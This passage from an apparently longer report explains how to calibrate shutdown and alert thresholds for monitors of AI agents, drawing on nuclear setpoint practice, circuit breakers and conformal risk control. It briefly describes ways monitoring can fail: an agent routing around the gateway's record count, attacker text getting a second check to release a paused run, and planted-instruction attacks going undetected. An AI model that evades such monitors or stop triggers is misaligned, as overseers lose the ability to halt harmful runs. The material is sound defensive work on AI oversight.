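Cho and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.957 for automatic action, such as resetting the agent, and 0.750 for alerting a person. The principle is sound, but the 86.4% precision at the lower threshold is only 2.1 percentage points higher than an alarm on every run would achieve, because 84.3% of runs failed. If a trigger on the company's records agent flagged 72% of safe runs, staff would receive about 7,200 false alerts a day.

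The 100% precision at the higher threshold also needs some caution, because the test included only about 63 successful runs. A monitor that wrongly stopped 4% of successful runs in the long term would still have about a one in thirteen chance of raising no false alarms in 63 such runs. The higher threshold lets nearly nine in ten failing runs continue, which is tolerable if failure means wasted computing time, as it mostly does here, but not if it means serious harm.

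Which of the two thresholds should be lower can also depend on how fast the harm happens. If a person needs five minutes to respond and the agent can do its damage in one, an alert comes too late, so the automatic stop needs the lower threshold even though it will cause more false alarms. Alerts also take up supervisors' time. At five minutes each, 100 false alerts would take a supervisor more than eight hours, a full working day.

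A correct prediction of failure may also give the operator nothing useful to do. The monitor may have learned to recognise hard tasks, and a restarted run would then probably fail too. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests for this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure. By the same standard, a shutdown trigger succeeds if the stop prevents the harm, even if the task never gets done.

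### When stopping does harm

Stopping an AI system can do much more harm than the lost time alone. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that watched AI agents and stepped in when it predicted failure. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning, both of which are much milder than a shutdown. The second model was good at predicting failure. Given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

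Its interventions still did a lot of damage. On a set of questions that required several steps of research, the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interventions and 38.5% of the time with the least harmful version. An agent built on GLM-4.7 did no worse with the best version and slightly worse with the others. The results differed mainly because the GLM-4.7 agent coped better with interruptions.

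Vasudev and colleagues give a simple condition for when interrupting helps:

failure rate > disruption rate ÷ (recovery rate + disruption rate)

The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot test with simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time. Interventions rescued 12% of its failures and ruined 56% of its successes. At those rates, intervening should help if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time, as this one did. In the full test, intervening helped by at most 2.8 percentage points.

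Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before using such a monitor. A pilot this small can reveal a large harm with little effort, but an agent that fails 89% of the time will succeed only five or six times, which leaves very little data for estimating a disruption rate. Their condition also treats all failures as equally bad. If a few failures are dangerous, preventing them can be worth ruining many successful runs.

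In a stock market, people can react to a trigger before it fires. After a turbulent 2015, China's regulators introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall from the previous day's close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to a 2017 draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, the index fell 5% on Monday 4 January, the breaker's first trading day, and reached 7% just seven minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday the index reached both levels again, and the whole session lasted about half an hour.

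The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that evening. According to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2016), the commission said the breaker had amplified the market's volatility. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). Analysts and investors complained that the two levels were too low and too close together. The American levels are 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day.

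Chen and colleagues suggest how a circuit breaker can trigger itself. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares don't want to be stuck with them when it closes the market, so they sell early as prices approach the threshold, which pushes prices closer to it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reports that market data support their model's predictions. Researchers disagree about whether the effect was at work in China that week, and prices might have fallen just as fast without a breaker.

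The magnet effect also makes it harder to choose a threshold from past data. Chen and colleagues warn that anyone relying on records from before a breaker existed can severely underestimate how often it will fire. People who use an AI system may adapt to its triggers too. Staff who know that the gateway halts a run at 50 records may start splitting large jobs into batches of 49, and the company would then overestimate the number of false alarms if it relied on its old records.

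### Why people disable triggers

If the company's supervisor dismissed every alarm without checking it, she would be right more than 99% of the time. With 100 false alarms a day, she would have good reason to stop paying attention. Somebody would probably turn the trigger off eventually to get the work done.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains that in process engineering, frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust in a safety function, and operators may then bypass it temporarily or permanently. People also have to investigate each trip and restart the process, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes.

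The simple cost calculation can allow too many false alarms because it doesn't account for staff disabling a trigger that interrupts them too often. If staff bypass a trigger half the time, its catch rate falls from 90% to 45%. A less sensitive trigger that catches 60% of dangerous runs and stays on would protect the company better. At $50,000 per dangerous run, the company could afford to stop 22% of its safe runs, but only if its staff would put up with more than 2,000 interruptions a day.

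Engineers can also weaken a trigger to avoid false alarms. In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path, and recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The feature delayed braking for one second while alerting the safety driver. The driver had been looking down and began braking only after the impact.

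Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its experimental system was driving. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that this removed a safety backup, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber's design reduced false alarms by relying on a person to intervene, but the company rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention.

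IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, requires designers to specify the maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye observes that safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they are preoccupied with whether the system will work in an emergency. An operator of AI agents could set a similar limit, preferably as a number of stops per week, because a small percentage can amount to many stops. For the records agent, stopping 1% of safe runs means about 700 interruptions a week.

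If a trigger exceeds the limit, the company can make each alarm less disruptive before it gives up any protection. The gateway could pause a suspicious run for a few seconds while a slower check examines it, and call a person only if both checks find a problem. If the second check cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real ones, staff would see about five false alarms a day instead of 100, while the overall catch rate would fall from 90% to about 86%. The catch rate could fall much further if an attacker's text can cause the second check to release a run that the first correctly paused.

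## Setting a threshold with an engineering margin

When a signal counts something and the operator knows how much of it does harm, an engineer can calculate the threshold by working backwards from that amount. Nuclear engineers set a reactor's automatic shutdown, or *trip*, this way. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees these settings at American plants. Its *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), or Regulatory Guide 1.105, Revision 4, endorses a 2018 standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), but plants may use another method that satisfies the regulations. The NRC is concerned about these settings because some plants had allowed too little for instrument error and may have operated outside their permitted limits as a result.

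### From the safety limit to the setpoint

The calculation starts from the *safety limit*, the value of an important quantity beyond which the barriers that contain radioactive material might fail. Regulations require the trip to correct the problem before the plant exceeds this limit, so the trip has to begin earlier.

To find out how early the trip must begin, analysts assume that it starts when a measured quantity reaches a certain value, then work out how bad conditions could become before the shutdown is complete. If even the worst result stays within the safety limit, they can use that value as the *analytical limit*.

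The two limits often apply to different quantities. In today's pressurised-water reactors, no instrument can measure the temperature of the fuel, so plants limit things they can measure to protect it. Paul Rebstock, the NRC engineer who led the work on an earlier draft of the guide, gives this example in the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*. The NRC released these papers with a notice that they represent his opinions from about 2015 and have no regulatory significance, but they explain the reasoning behind the method more fully than the final guide does.

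Instruments also make errors. Engineers estimate the *total loop uncertainty*, an allowance for error in the whole chain from the sensor to the trip signal, and subtract it from the analytical limit. For a quantity that becomes dangerous as it rises,

limiting setpoint = analytical limit − total loop uncertainty

The limiting setpoint is the latest setting the plant can use. Plants typically choose a slightly earlier one, the *nominal setpoint*, to leave some margin.

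The setting is fixed, but the value at which the trip actually happens varies with the error at that moment. In its 2014 draft, the NRC called this value the *trippoint*. Nobody can know it exactly, even during a test, because the test equipment has errors too.

### Estimating and combining the errors

For each kind of random error, the NRC asks for an estimated range that meets a standard of 95% probability at 95% confidence, or "95/95". The probability is the share of all such errors that must fall within the range. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. If engineers repeated the sampling and calculation many times, at least 95% of the ranges would contain at least 95% of all such errors.

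A small sample therefore needs a wide range. For errors that follow a bell curve, engineers using standard tables multiply the sample's standard deviation (a measure of spread) by about 3.4 after ten measurements and 2.2 after a hundred. If they knew the true spread, they could multiply it by 1.96. Several companies complained to the NRC that using these multipliers could lower a setpoint so far that the plant would trip constantly or couldn't run at all.

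When engineers have too few measurements for statistics, they choose a *bounding value* large enough to cover the error and record their reasons. Rebstock thought this value should normally be at least the largest error observed. He was unconvinced by a suggestion to treat the largest observed error as three standard deviations, which would have let plants reduce it by a third before combining it with the other errors.

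Errors combine in two ways. If they are random and independent, they will rarely all be large and in the same direction at once, so engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares. A *bias*, an error that always goes in the same direction, never cancels out, so they add it in full. They usually add errors that depend on each other as well, although the NRC also accepts other suitable statistical methods. In symbols,

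total uncertainty = √(r₁² + r₂² + …) + b₁ + b₂ + …

where each r is an independent random error and each b is a bias or a dependent error. In a 2015 redraft of the guide, also among the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents*, Rebstock wanted plants to show that errors really were independent before using the square root. He also wanted each error to follow a bell curve or fit inside one.

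### A threshold for the records agent

Suppose the company that uses the records agent has improved its backups, so serious harm now begins at 1,000 changed records in a run. The agent makes at most 20 changes a second, and it stops 10 seconds after the true count reaches the trip value. It can change 200 more records in that time, so the analytical limit is 800.

The gateway's count isn't exact. When the database times out and the agent repeats a change, the gateway may count it twice or not at all, which causes errors of up to 30 in either direction. The gateway also has to estimate the size of bulk commands, and the largest error in a handful of tests was 40. Some changes set off others inside the database that the gateway never sees, so it also undercounts by 20. If the first two errors are independent, the calculation is:

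| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Harm begins | 1,000 |
| Changes during the stop (20 × 10) | −200 |
| Analytical limit | 800 |
| Independent random errors, √(30² + 40²) | −50 |
| Undercount | −20 |
| Highest acceptable threshold | 730 |

With this threshold, the agent may really have changed anywhere between 700 and 800 records when the gateway fires.

Adding all three errors gives 90 and a threshold of 710. The company should use 710 if the two random errors tend to be large together, perhaps because a busy database causes both. If they are only partly correlated, it can replace the 50 with √(30² + 40² + 2ρ × 30 × 40), where ρ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 61 and a threshold of 719.

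The company can set the threshold below 730. If its largest legitimate job is still the 400 address updates, a threshold of 500 would add 230 records of margin without stopping any job it has seen. If ordinary jobs changed 900 records, however, no threshold could let them finish and still protect the database. Rebstock advised a plant in that position to look for better instruments or calibrate them more often, without changing the allowance for error.

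The agent's speed matters much more than the counting errors. It could triple if a new version of the model works faster, or if the agent starts two sub-agents that edit records at the same time. The last column below assumes a perfect count.

| Changes per second | Analytical limit | Highest acceptable threshold | Records changed if the threshold stays at 730 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 730 | 930 |
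| 30 | 700 | 630 | 1,030 |
| 60 | 400 | 330 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 0 | None | 1,730 |

At 60 changes a second, the old threshold lets about 1,330 changes through, or up to 1,400 if the gateway undercounts by the most the company has allowed for. Above 93 changes a second, the allowances for delay and error exceed 1,000 records, so even a threshold of zero is too high.

The gateway therefore has to enforce the limit of 20 a second. The figure can't just be the fastest speed seen so far, because the next model may be faster. If the company wants a higher threshold, halving the time the stop takes would raise it by 100 records, while eliminating the 40-record error would raise it by only 20.

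Better measurement can still be valuable when a system runs close to its limits. A commenter quoted in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) lists more than two dozen nuclear plants that were allowed to raise their power by up to 1.7% because they used a more accurate flow meter. But a plant has to prove that its instruments are accurate. According to the same commenter, the NRC refused in 2006 to let the LaSalle plant in Illinois raise a cooling-water limit from 100°F to 101.5°F because LaSalle hadn't shown that its proposed new thermometers were accurate enough.

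### Drift and the as-found check

An instrument's calibration also changes over time, which engineers call *drift*. Another commenter reminded the NRC that in reports from American plants between January 1972 and June 1973, the most common abnormal event was a protective setpoint drifting outside its limits. In 1975, ISA set up a subcommittee to study the problem.

Suppose a manufacturer says that a pressure sensor drifts by up to 0.25% of its range in six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives an allowance of 1%. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5%. The first method assumes that the sensor may keep drifting in the same direction, and the second assumes that each period's drift is independent of the one before.

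Rebstock preferred addition unless a plant could justify another method. He pointed out that a manufacturer could describe the same steady drift as 1% a year or 0.5% every six months, but the square-root method would turn the six-month figure into only 0.71% a year. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (2014) argued for the industry that addition over long periods could produce unreasonably large allowances. The NRC recounts this argument in the final guide without choosing between the two methods. Addition is the safer choice for a margin when there is no evidence that the drift changes direction.

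At the next calibration, technicians measure the setpoint before adjusting it. They compare this *as-found* value with the *as-left* value from the previous calibration. If the difference is greater than the plant expected, they must immediately find out whether the equipment is working properly before returning it to service. The check applies in both directions because a setpoint that has moved far towards earlier trips, although it does not endanger the reactor, may mean that the instrument is broken or that the calculations behind the setpoint are wrong.

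It is safer to overestimate the error when calculating the margin, but to underestimate it when deciding how much change to accept at the as-found check, because a wide tolerance could hide a failing instrument. A plant that uses the same generous drift figure for both will have a safe margin but a weak check. Rebstock suggested a tolerance that would wrongly flag about 5% of healthy instruments, and accepted that engineers would have to judge whether a change slightly over the limit was due to chance.

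A threshold stored in software doesn't drift, as the NRC noted in its 2014 draft, but rounding and delays can still affect the signal. The records agent's gateway could also start counting differently after a software update. To check for this, the company could run a monthly script that makes exactly 700 changes to a copy of the database. If the gateway counted 680 last month and counts 610 now, it may have started treating some bulk commands as single changes. A count of 750 would be safer but would still need explaining. The company should also run the script while the database is busy, because a runaway agent will probably cause heavy traffic and the count may be least accurate then.

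### The dispute over the NRC's margin

The NRC's 2014 draft drew more than 600 comments, and one of the main disagreements was over how often a trip could be late. Rebstock argued that a range covering 95% of errors leaves out 5%, but that half of those errors make the trip early. If a plant subtracts the full uncertainty from the analytical limit, an instrument channel therefore has only a 2.5% chance of tripping too late.

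The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American nuclear industry, said that 5% was the established standard and that the NRC had already approved a method based on it. Allowing 5% would reduce the margin for random error by about 16%, from 1.96 standard deviations to 1.645. For the records agent, the allowance would fall from 50 to 42 and the threshold would rise from 730 to 738, a difference equal to less than half a second of the agent's work.

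GE Hitachi, a reactor manufacturer, argued that the stricter figure would barely improve safety but could cause many more spurious trips, because it would move the setpoint closer to normal operation. It also cited the NRC's own statistics handbook to support a one-sided calculation, which considers only errors in the dangerous direction. The Nuclear Energy Institute added that the error around a setpoint and the distance from the setpoint to the analytical limit are separate, so a 95/95 rule for the error doesn't determine the distance.

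Rebstock agreed that 95/95 was a rule about the quality of the error data. He said the NRC had never required a particular chance of a timely trip, whether 95% or 97.5%. But the ISA standard called for subtracting the full uncertainty, and he saw no justification for subtracting less. Many plants couldn't show that their data met 95/95, so their estimates of error might already be too small. Some companies replied that their safety analyses contained extra margin. Rebstock didn't want to rely on that margin because nobody had measured it.

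Rebstock also estimated informally that the smaller margin would make a late trip 7.85 times as likely in a reactor with four instrument channels that trips when any two of them detect a problem. The trip is late only if at least three channels are late. If each channel has a 5% chance of being late, this happens about once in 2,100 emergencies, compared with about once in 16,300 at 2.5%. These figures agree with his estimate.

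Those odds assume that the channels make their errors independently. Four copies of the same gateway software would probably all miscount in the same way, so an AI operator couldn't claim the same benefit from having four.

The NRC eventually abandoned the 2014 draft. ISA revised its standard in 2018, with the NRC and reactor manufacturers represented on its committees. The NRC then wrote a new draft that endorsed the revised standard without exceptions. Rebstock formally disagreed with two aspects of the new draft in a statement called a *non-concurrence*. The NRC reviewed the statement and concluded that the draft didn't need to change. When a commenter raised GE Hitachi's objection again in 2020, the agency replied that the ISA committee had already addressed the company's concerns.

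The final guide requires 95/95 for the error estimates but gives no figure for the chance of a late trip. The ISA standard still tells plants to subtract the total uncertainty, as Rebstock wanted. If the errors are symmetrical and a plant subtracts the full two-sided range, the chance of a late trip is still about 2.5%, but the NRC didn't require this. In its replies to comments, the NRC relied instead on redundancy, saying that several channels that each meet 95/95 give reasonable assurance of protection.

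### Why a risk score has no safety limit

The method works for an AI signal if someone can say in advance what level would be harmful. An operator could use it for money spent, emails sent, data copied out of a network, or the temperature of a room that an agent is cooling.

The error allowance covers only the kinds of error that the operator has measured or thought of. An agent that finds a route around the gateway can change any number of records without raising the count, and sampling ordinary counting errors would not reveal this. A reactor's margin has to allow for sensor failures, but not for the reactor looking for ways around its sensors.

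A risk score from a second model has no equivalent of the 1,000 records, because nothing in particular fails when the score reaches 80. Squaring every score would change the distances between scores without changing how dangerous the runs are. The operator therefore has no fixed point from which to subtract a margin.

Allowing for delay is just as hard. The agent can change at most 200 records in 10 seconds, but its score could jump from 5 to 95 after a single action. The company also cannot measure the score's error as it would measure a counting error, because there is no true score to compare it with. Scoring the same run twice tests the model's consistency but not its accuracy.

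Plants can't measure fuel temperature directly either, but engineers can calculate how the fuel will behave from quantities they do measure, and set limits on those. Nobody has a comparable calculation that links a risk score to the damage an agent will do. So the operator has to choose the score's threshold based on what happened in past runs, and can keep a limit on the number of changes as a backstop for when the score is wrong.

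## Calibrating a threshold from recorded runs

For a risk score, the company can calculate a threshold from past runs. It first collects a *calibration set* of the records agent's runs, which staff label safe or unsafe. The company notes the highest score that each safe run reached, sorts those scores from highest to lowest, and counts down by the number of safe runs it is willing to stop. It then sets the threshold just above the next score.

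### From labelled runs to a threshold

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a trigger this way for AI agents that fix software faults. A monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps, first at step 5 and then every three steps, and estimates the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the trigger ends the run to save money. Successful runs count as "safe" here, because ending one throws away a solution.

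For agents built on the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers had 90 successful runs, with 348 scores in total. They kept only each run's highest score, because a single score at the threshold stops the whole run. A threshold set above 95% of all 348 scores could have stopped 17 of the 90 runs (19%), if each of the 17 highest scores came from a different run.

With a 5% budget, the trigger can stop four of the 90 runs (4.5, rounded down), so the threshold was set just above the fifth-highest score, at 0.876. In a later test, the trigger stopped a run that would have succeeded, after the agent's repeated attempts to recover a stuck terminal raised the score to 0.955. It let a failing run finish because the score never rose above 0.550. In that run, the agent's own tests had passed, and the agent appeared ready to submit its work.

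A language model asked for a risk score usually gives a whole number, so several safe runs may share the score at the cut-off. The trigger then has to stop all of them or none. Liang and colleagues put the threshold above the tied scores, so the trigger stops fewer runs.

The company must also finish building the scoring model before it calibrates the threshold. A model will probably score the runs it was trained on more accurately than new ones. Liang and colleagues caution that their 90 runs are not an independent check, because they had used the tasks behind those runs to choose between versions of the monitor.

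All of this assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same mix of jobs, users and agent behaviour. Some methods need only *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the recorded runs and the next run is equally likely. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies this condition to whole runs, so the steps within a run can depend on each other.

The assumption did not hold in the tests of StopLoss, where the calibration runs came from a different collection of tasks. The same threshold wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one set of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified, and 27.8% on another, SWE-bench Pro. The trigger still reduced the cost per solved task on SWE-bench Pro by 24%, because the runs it ended would have been expensive, so an operator who looked only at cost would have missed the wrongly stopped runs.

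### Three rules for a 5% budget

Even when the assumption holds, the plain rule that Liang and colleagues use stops successful runs slightly too often. If the next successful run is ranked with the 90 recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 91 places. The trigger will stop it if it takes one of the top five, which has a 5/91 chance, or 5.5%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a correction. If a threshold stops k of the n safe runs in the calibration set, their rule accepts it only when

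(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ budget.

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next run as though the trigger had stopped it too. With 90 runs, k can be at most 3, which gives 4/91, or 4.4%. The threshold therefore moves up to just above the fourth-highest score.

The same method can limit losses that vary in size, such as the staff time lost to each false alarm. The operator adds up the losses in the calibration set, adds the largest loss that one run could cause, and divides by n + 1. This works only if moving the threshold in one direction never increases the loss on any run. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold never causes more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the true loss can exceed the budget by almost any amount.

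Conformal risk control keeps to the budget on average over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected, but the company has only one. If the safe runs in that set happened to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and will stop too many safe runs for as long as the company uses it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this kind of variation with a program that outlines growths in images of the gut. They calibrated it on 1,000 images to miss at most 10% of each growth on average, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. Some of that variation came from the choice of test images.

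An operator who will calibrate once and rely on the result for months may want more assurance than an average. A stricter rule accepts a threshold only if a trigger with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would be unlikely to do so well on the calibration set. In symbols, the rule allows k stops among n safe runs if

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

where α is the budget, δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from n. With both set at 5%, this is the NRC's 95/95 standard applied to scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses this rule for monitors that read an AI model's internal activity. With 100 safe cases the trigger may stop only one. A trigger with a true rate of 5% would stop one or none of the 100 about 3.7% of the time, but two or fewer about 12% of the time.

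Suppose the company has 100 safe runs of the records agent, and the highest scores are 81, 74, 70, 66, 63, 58 and 55. The last two columns follow from the formulas, assuming that ties are rare.

| Rule | Safe runs it may stop (of 100) | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 59 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal | 4 | 64 | 5.0% | 44% |
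| 95% confidence | 1 | 75 | 2.0% | 4% |

A simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) matches the first row. It used 1,000 artificial data sets, each with about 500 cases of the kind to be protected from false alarms, and set a threshold on each with the plain rule. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate of false alarms below 5%. Splitting the data into five parts and averaging the error rates, a common precaution called cross-validation, did no better.

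The 95% rule gives the most assurance about false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous runs continue. The five unsafe runs that the company scored earlier reached 41, 55, 67, 80 and 93. The 95% rule's threshold of 75 catches two of them, while the other rules' thresholds of 59 and 64 each catch three.

Labelling mistakes can push the threshold in the same direction. A dangerous run that staff have wrongly labelled safe will often have a high score, and only the highest few scores determine the threshold. If the runs that scored 81 and 74 were mislabelled, 98 safe runs would remain, and the 95% rule would put the threshold at 67 instead of 75. The trigger would then catch three of the five unsafe runs. Someone should therefore reread the highest-scoring runs labelled safe before calculating the threshold.

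### How many safe runs are enough

The calibration set can be smallest when the trigger is not allowed to stop any safe run in it. For conformal control, k is then 0 and the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a 5% budget needs at least 19 safe runs and a 1% budget needs at least 99.

The 95% rule needs about three times as many. If a threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 5%, each safe run has a 95% chance of staying below it, so all n stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The company needs this to be 5% or less:

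0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4.

That means 59 runs. For a 1% budget, replacing 0.95 with 0.99 gives 298.1, or 299 runs.

| False-alarm budget | Safe runs needed, conformal | Safe runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The same calculation produced the 33,000 runs that the company would need to show a false-alarm rate of 0.009%.

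Nuclear engineers call this Wilks' formula, after a statistical result from 1941. Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced it to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017). An analyst simulates a plant 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and takes the worst result as a limit that covers 95% of outcomes, with 95% confidence.

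The formula works for a distribution of any shape, unlike the multipliers for instrument errors, which assume a bell curve. Blatman and colleagues warn that assuming a bell curve with a small, lopsided sample can make the limit too low. Risk scores are often lopsided, with most runs near zero and a few much higher. Too low a limit would give the records agent more false alarms rather than more misses.

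Because the trigger can stop only a whole number of runs, the 95% rule is often stricter than 95% confidence requires. It allows no stops with 59 to 92 safe runs, although the confidence reaches 99.1% at 92, and it allows one stop with 93. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this rounding as a major limitation of Wilks' method because it makes the limits more extreme than necessary. The effect shrinks as the data grow. With the 372 safe cases in one of Gao's data sets, the 95% rule allows 11 stops, compared with 17 for conformal control and 18 for the plain rule.

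With too few runs, both the conformal and the 95% rules set the threshold at infinity, so the trigger never fires. This happened in *ConfGuard* (2026), which tests a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. Each calibration had 50 engines, but a 1% budget needs 99. One of Gao's tests had only 23 safe cases, too few for even a 10% budget at 95% confidence. Gao points out that the resulting lack of false alarms should not count as a success.

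An infinite threshold stays within the false-alarm budget, but the trigger can never fire. If the company has too few runs, it should either choose a threshold by judgement and accept an unknown false-alarm rate, or have a person check the agent's work until there are enough runs.

As Gao notes, the 95% rule also requires the runs to be independent, and exchangeability alone isn't enough. Sixty runs that merge the same two accounts are closer to one independent run than to 60. In another test, where an agent tried each task ten times, Gao counted each task's attempts as a single case.

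### A test on wrong answers and harmful replies

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the conformal and high-confidence rules with more elaborate monitors. Their signal is a safety score from another model, so the alarm sounds when it falls below the threshold, but the calibration is otherwise the same. They used three sources of data:

- Two language models solved mathematics problems step by step, and a wrong final answer counted as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. The signal came from a model that a team had trained to judge each step of a solution.
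- In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people had tried to coax a model into harmful replies and then rated how well they had succeeded. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety filter, scored the conversation after each turn.
- FineHarm contains single exchanges, some of them with harmful replies. The signal came from a small model trained on FineHarm itself to detect harm word by word.

The rival monitors were two versions of the e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. Both train a separate classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one, and they sound the alarm when this ratio is high enough. The "anytime" version uses a sequential test, which allows repeated checking, and with a 5% budget it sounds the alarm at a ratio of 20. The "PAC" version sets its alarm level from additional successful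 runs.

Almost all the monitors kept their false alarms within the budget across ten repetitions. The exception was the anytime e-valuator on Mistral's answers, which exceeded its bound at both the 5% and 10% budgets. Its guarantee applies to the exact ratio, but the classifiers only estimate that ratio, so an operator can get more false alarms than expected even if the guarantee is sound. Mistral solved few problems, so the classifiers may have had too few correct solutions to learn from.

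No monitor was best at detection on every dataset. On the mathematics problems, the anytime e-valuator caught the most wrong answers when the budget was small, but it also exceeded its limit at those budgets. The PAC version and the high-confidence threshold caught about the same number, and the conformal threshold caught somewhat more than the high-confidence one, as expected from its looser guarantee. The PAC version did best on the red-teaming conversations, and the two simple thresholds did best on FineHarm.

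The simple thresholds were clearly faster. On the mathematics problems, they raised the alarm about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught, while the e-valuators did so much later. This comparison may slightly overstate the simple thresholds' advantage, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, and the e-valuators may have caught additional ones that became recognisable only near the end. Even so, a single threshold is much easier to build than a classifier for every step, and for a shutdown trigger an earlier alarm can matter more than a few extra detections.

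The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of rule. With the specially trained model on FineHarm, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful replies, but with Llama Guard on the red-teaming conversations, they always caught fewer than 80%. The researchers also tried a signal that needs no separate scoring model, Mistral's own confidence in the least certain word of each step of its answers. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors using this signal caught around half of the wrong answers. Stopping 30% of runs at random would have caught 30% of them, and monitors using the model trained to judge steps caught over 90%.

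A signal can rank runs well and still be useless at a small false-alarm budget. One of Gao's monitors checked whether agents obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. It scored a harmful attempt above a harmless one 92% of the time, but at the threshold calibrated for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt. A few harmless runs with very high scores can cause this, because they raise the threshold but barely affect the ranking.

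StopLoss has a weaker signal. On SWE-bench Verified, its signal ranked the failing run higher only about 62% of the time when comparing runs that had cost about the same so far. The trigger caught 5% of failures on that benchmark.

Wrong answers to mathematics problems are not dangerous, and nobody in these data sets was trying to fool the monitor. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold inherits any weakness of its signal, including vulnerability to deliberate attack. Their results are good evidence that the calibration rules control false alarms when the assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence of how many dangerous runs a trigger would catch in use.

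### Calibrating for misses

The same procedure can limit misses, using the unsafe runs instead of the safe ones. The company sorts the unsafe runs by the highest score each one reached, from lowest to highest. Under conformal control, a threshold that misses m of the n₀ unsafe runs passes if (m + 1)/(n₀ + 1) is no higher than the limit on misses. The company then chooses the highest threshold that passes, because it causes the fewest false alarms.

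With five unsafe runs, the company's best threshold is 41, which catches all five. The next unsafe run would still have a one in six chance of scoring below 41, so the company can't promise an average miss rate lower than about 17%. It can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 45%.

A 5% limit on misses requires 19 unsafe runs if it only has to hold on average, or 59 if it has to hold with 95% confidence, the same numbers as for false alarms. But the records agent produces 59 safe runs in less than ten minutes and takes about two months to produce 59 unsafe ones. Collecting enough unsafe runs for a 1% limit with 95% confidence would take nearly ten months, and by then the company will probably have changed the model. These estimates also assume that someone recognises every unsafe run. The trigger makes this harder once it is in use, because people may never find out whether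 a run it stopped early would have done harm.

The company could stage dangerous runs, for example by planting instructions in test messages. The guarantee would then cover attacks like the staged ones, but real attackers may do something else. Staging may also produce too few examples. Gao's test included 119 security cases with ten attempts at each, and 38 of them had a harmful attempt, two fewer than the minimum he had set in advance.

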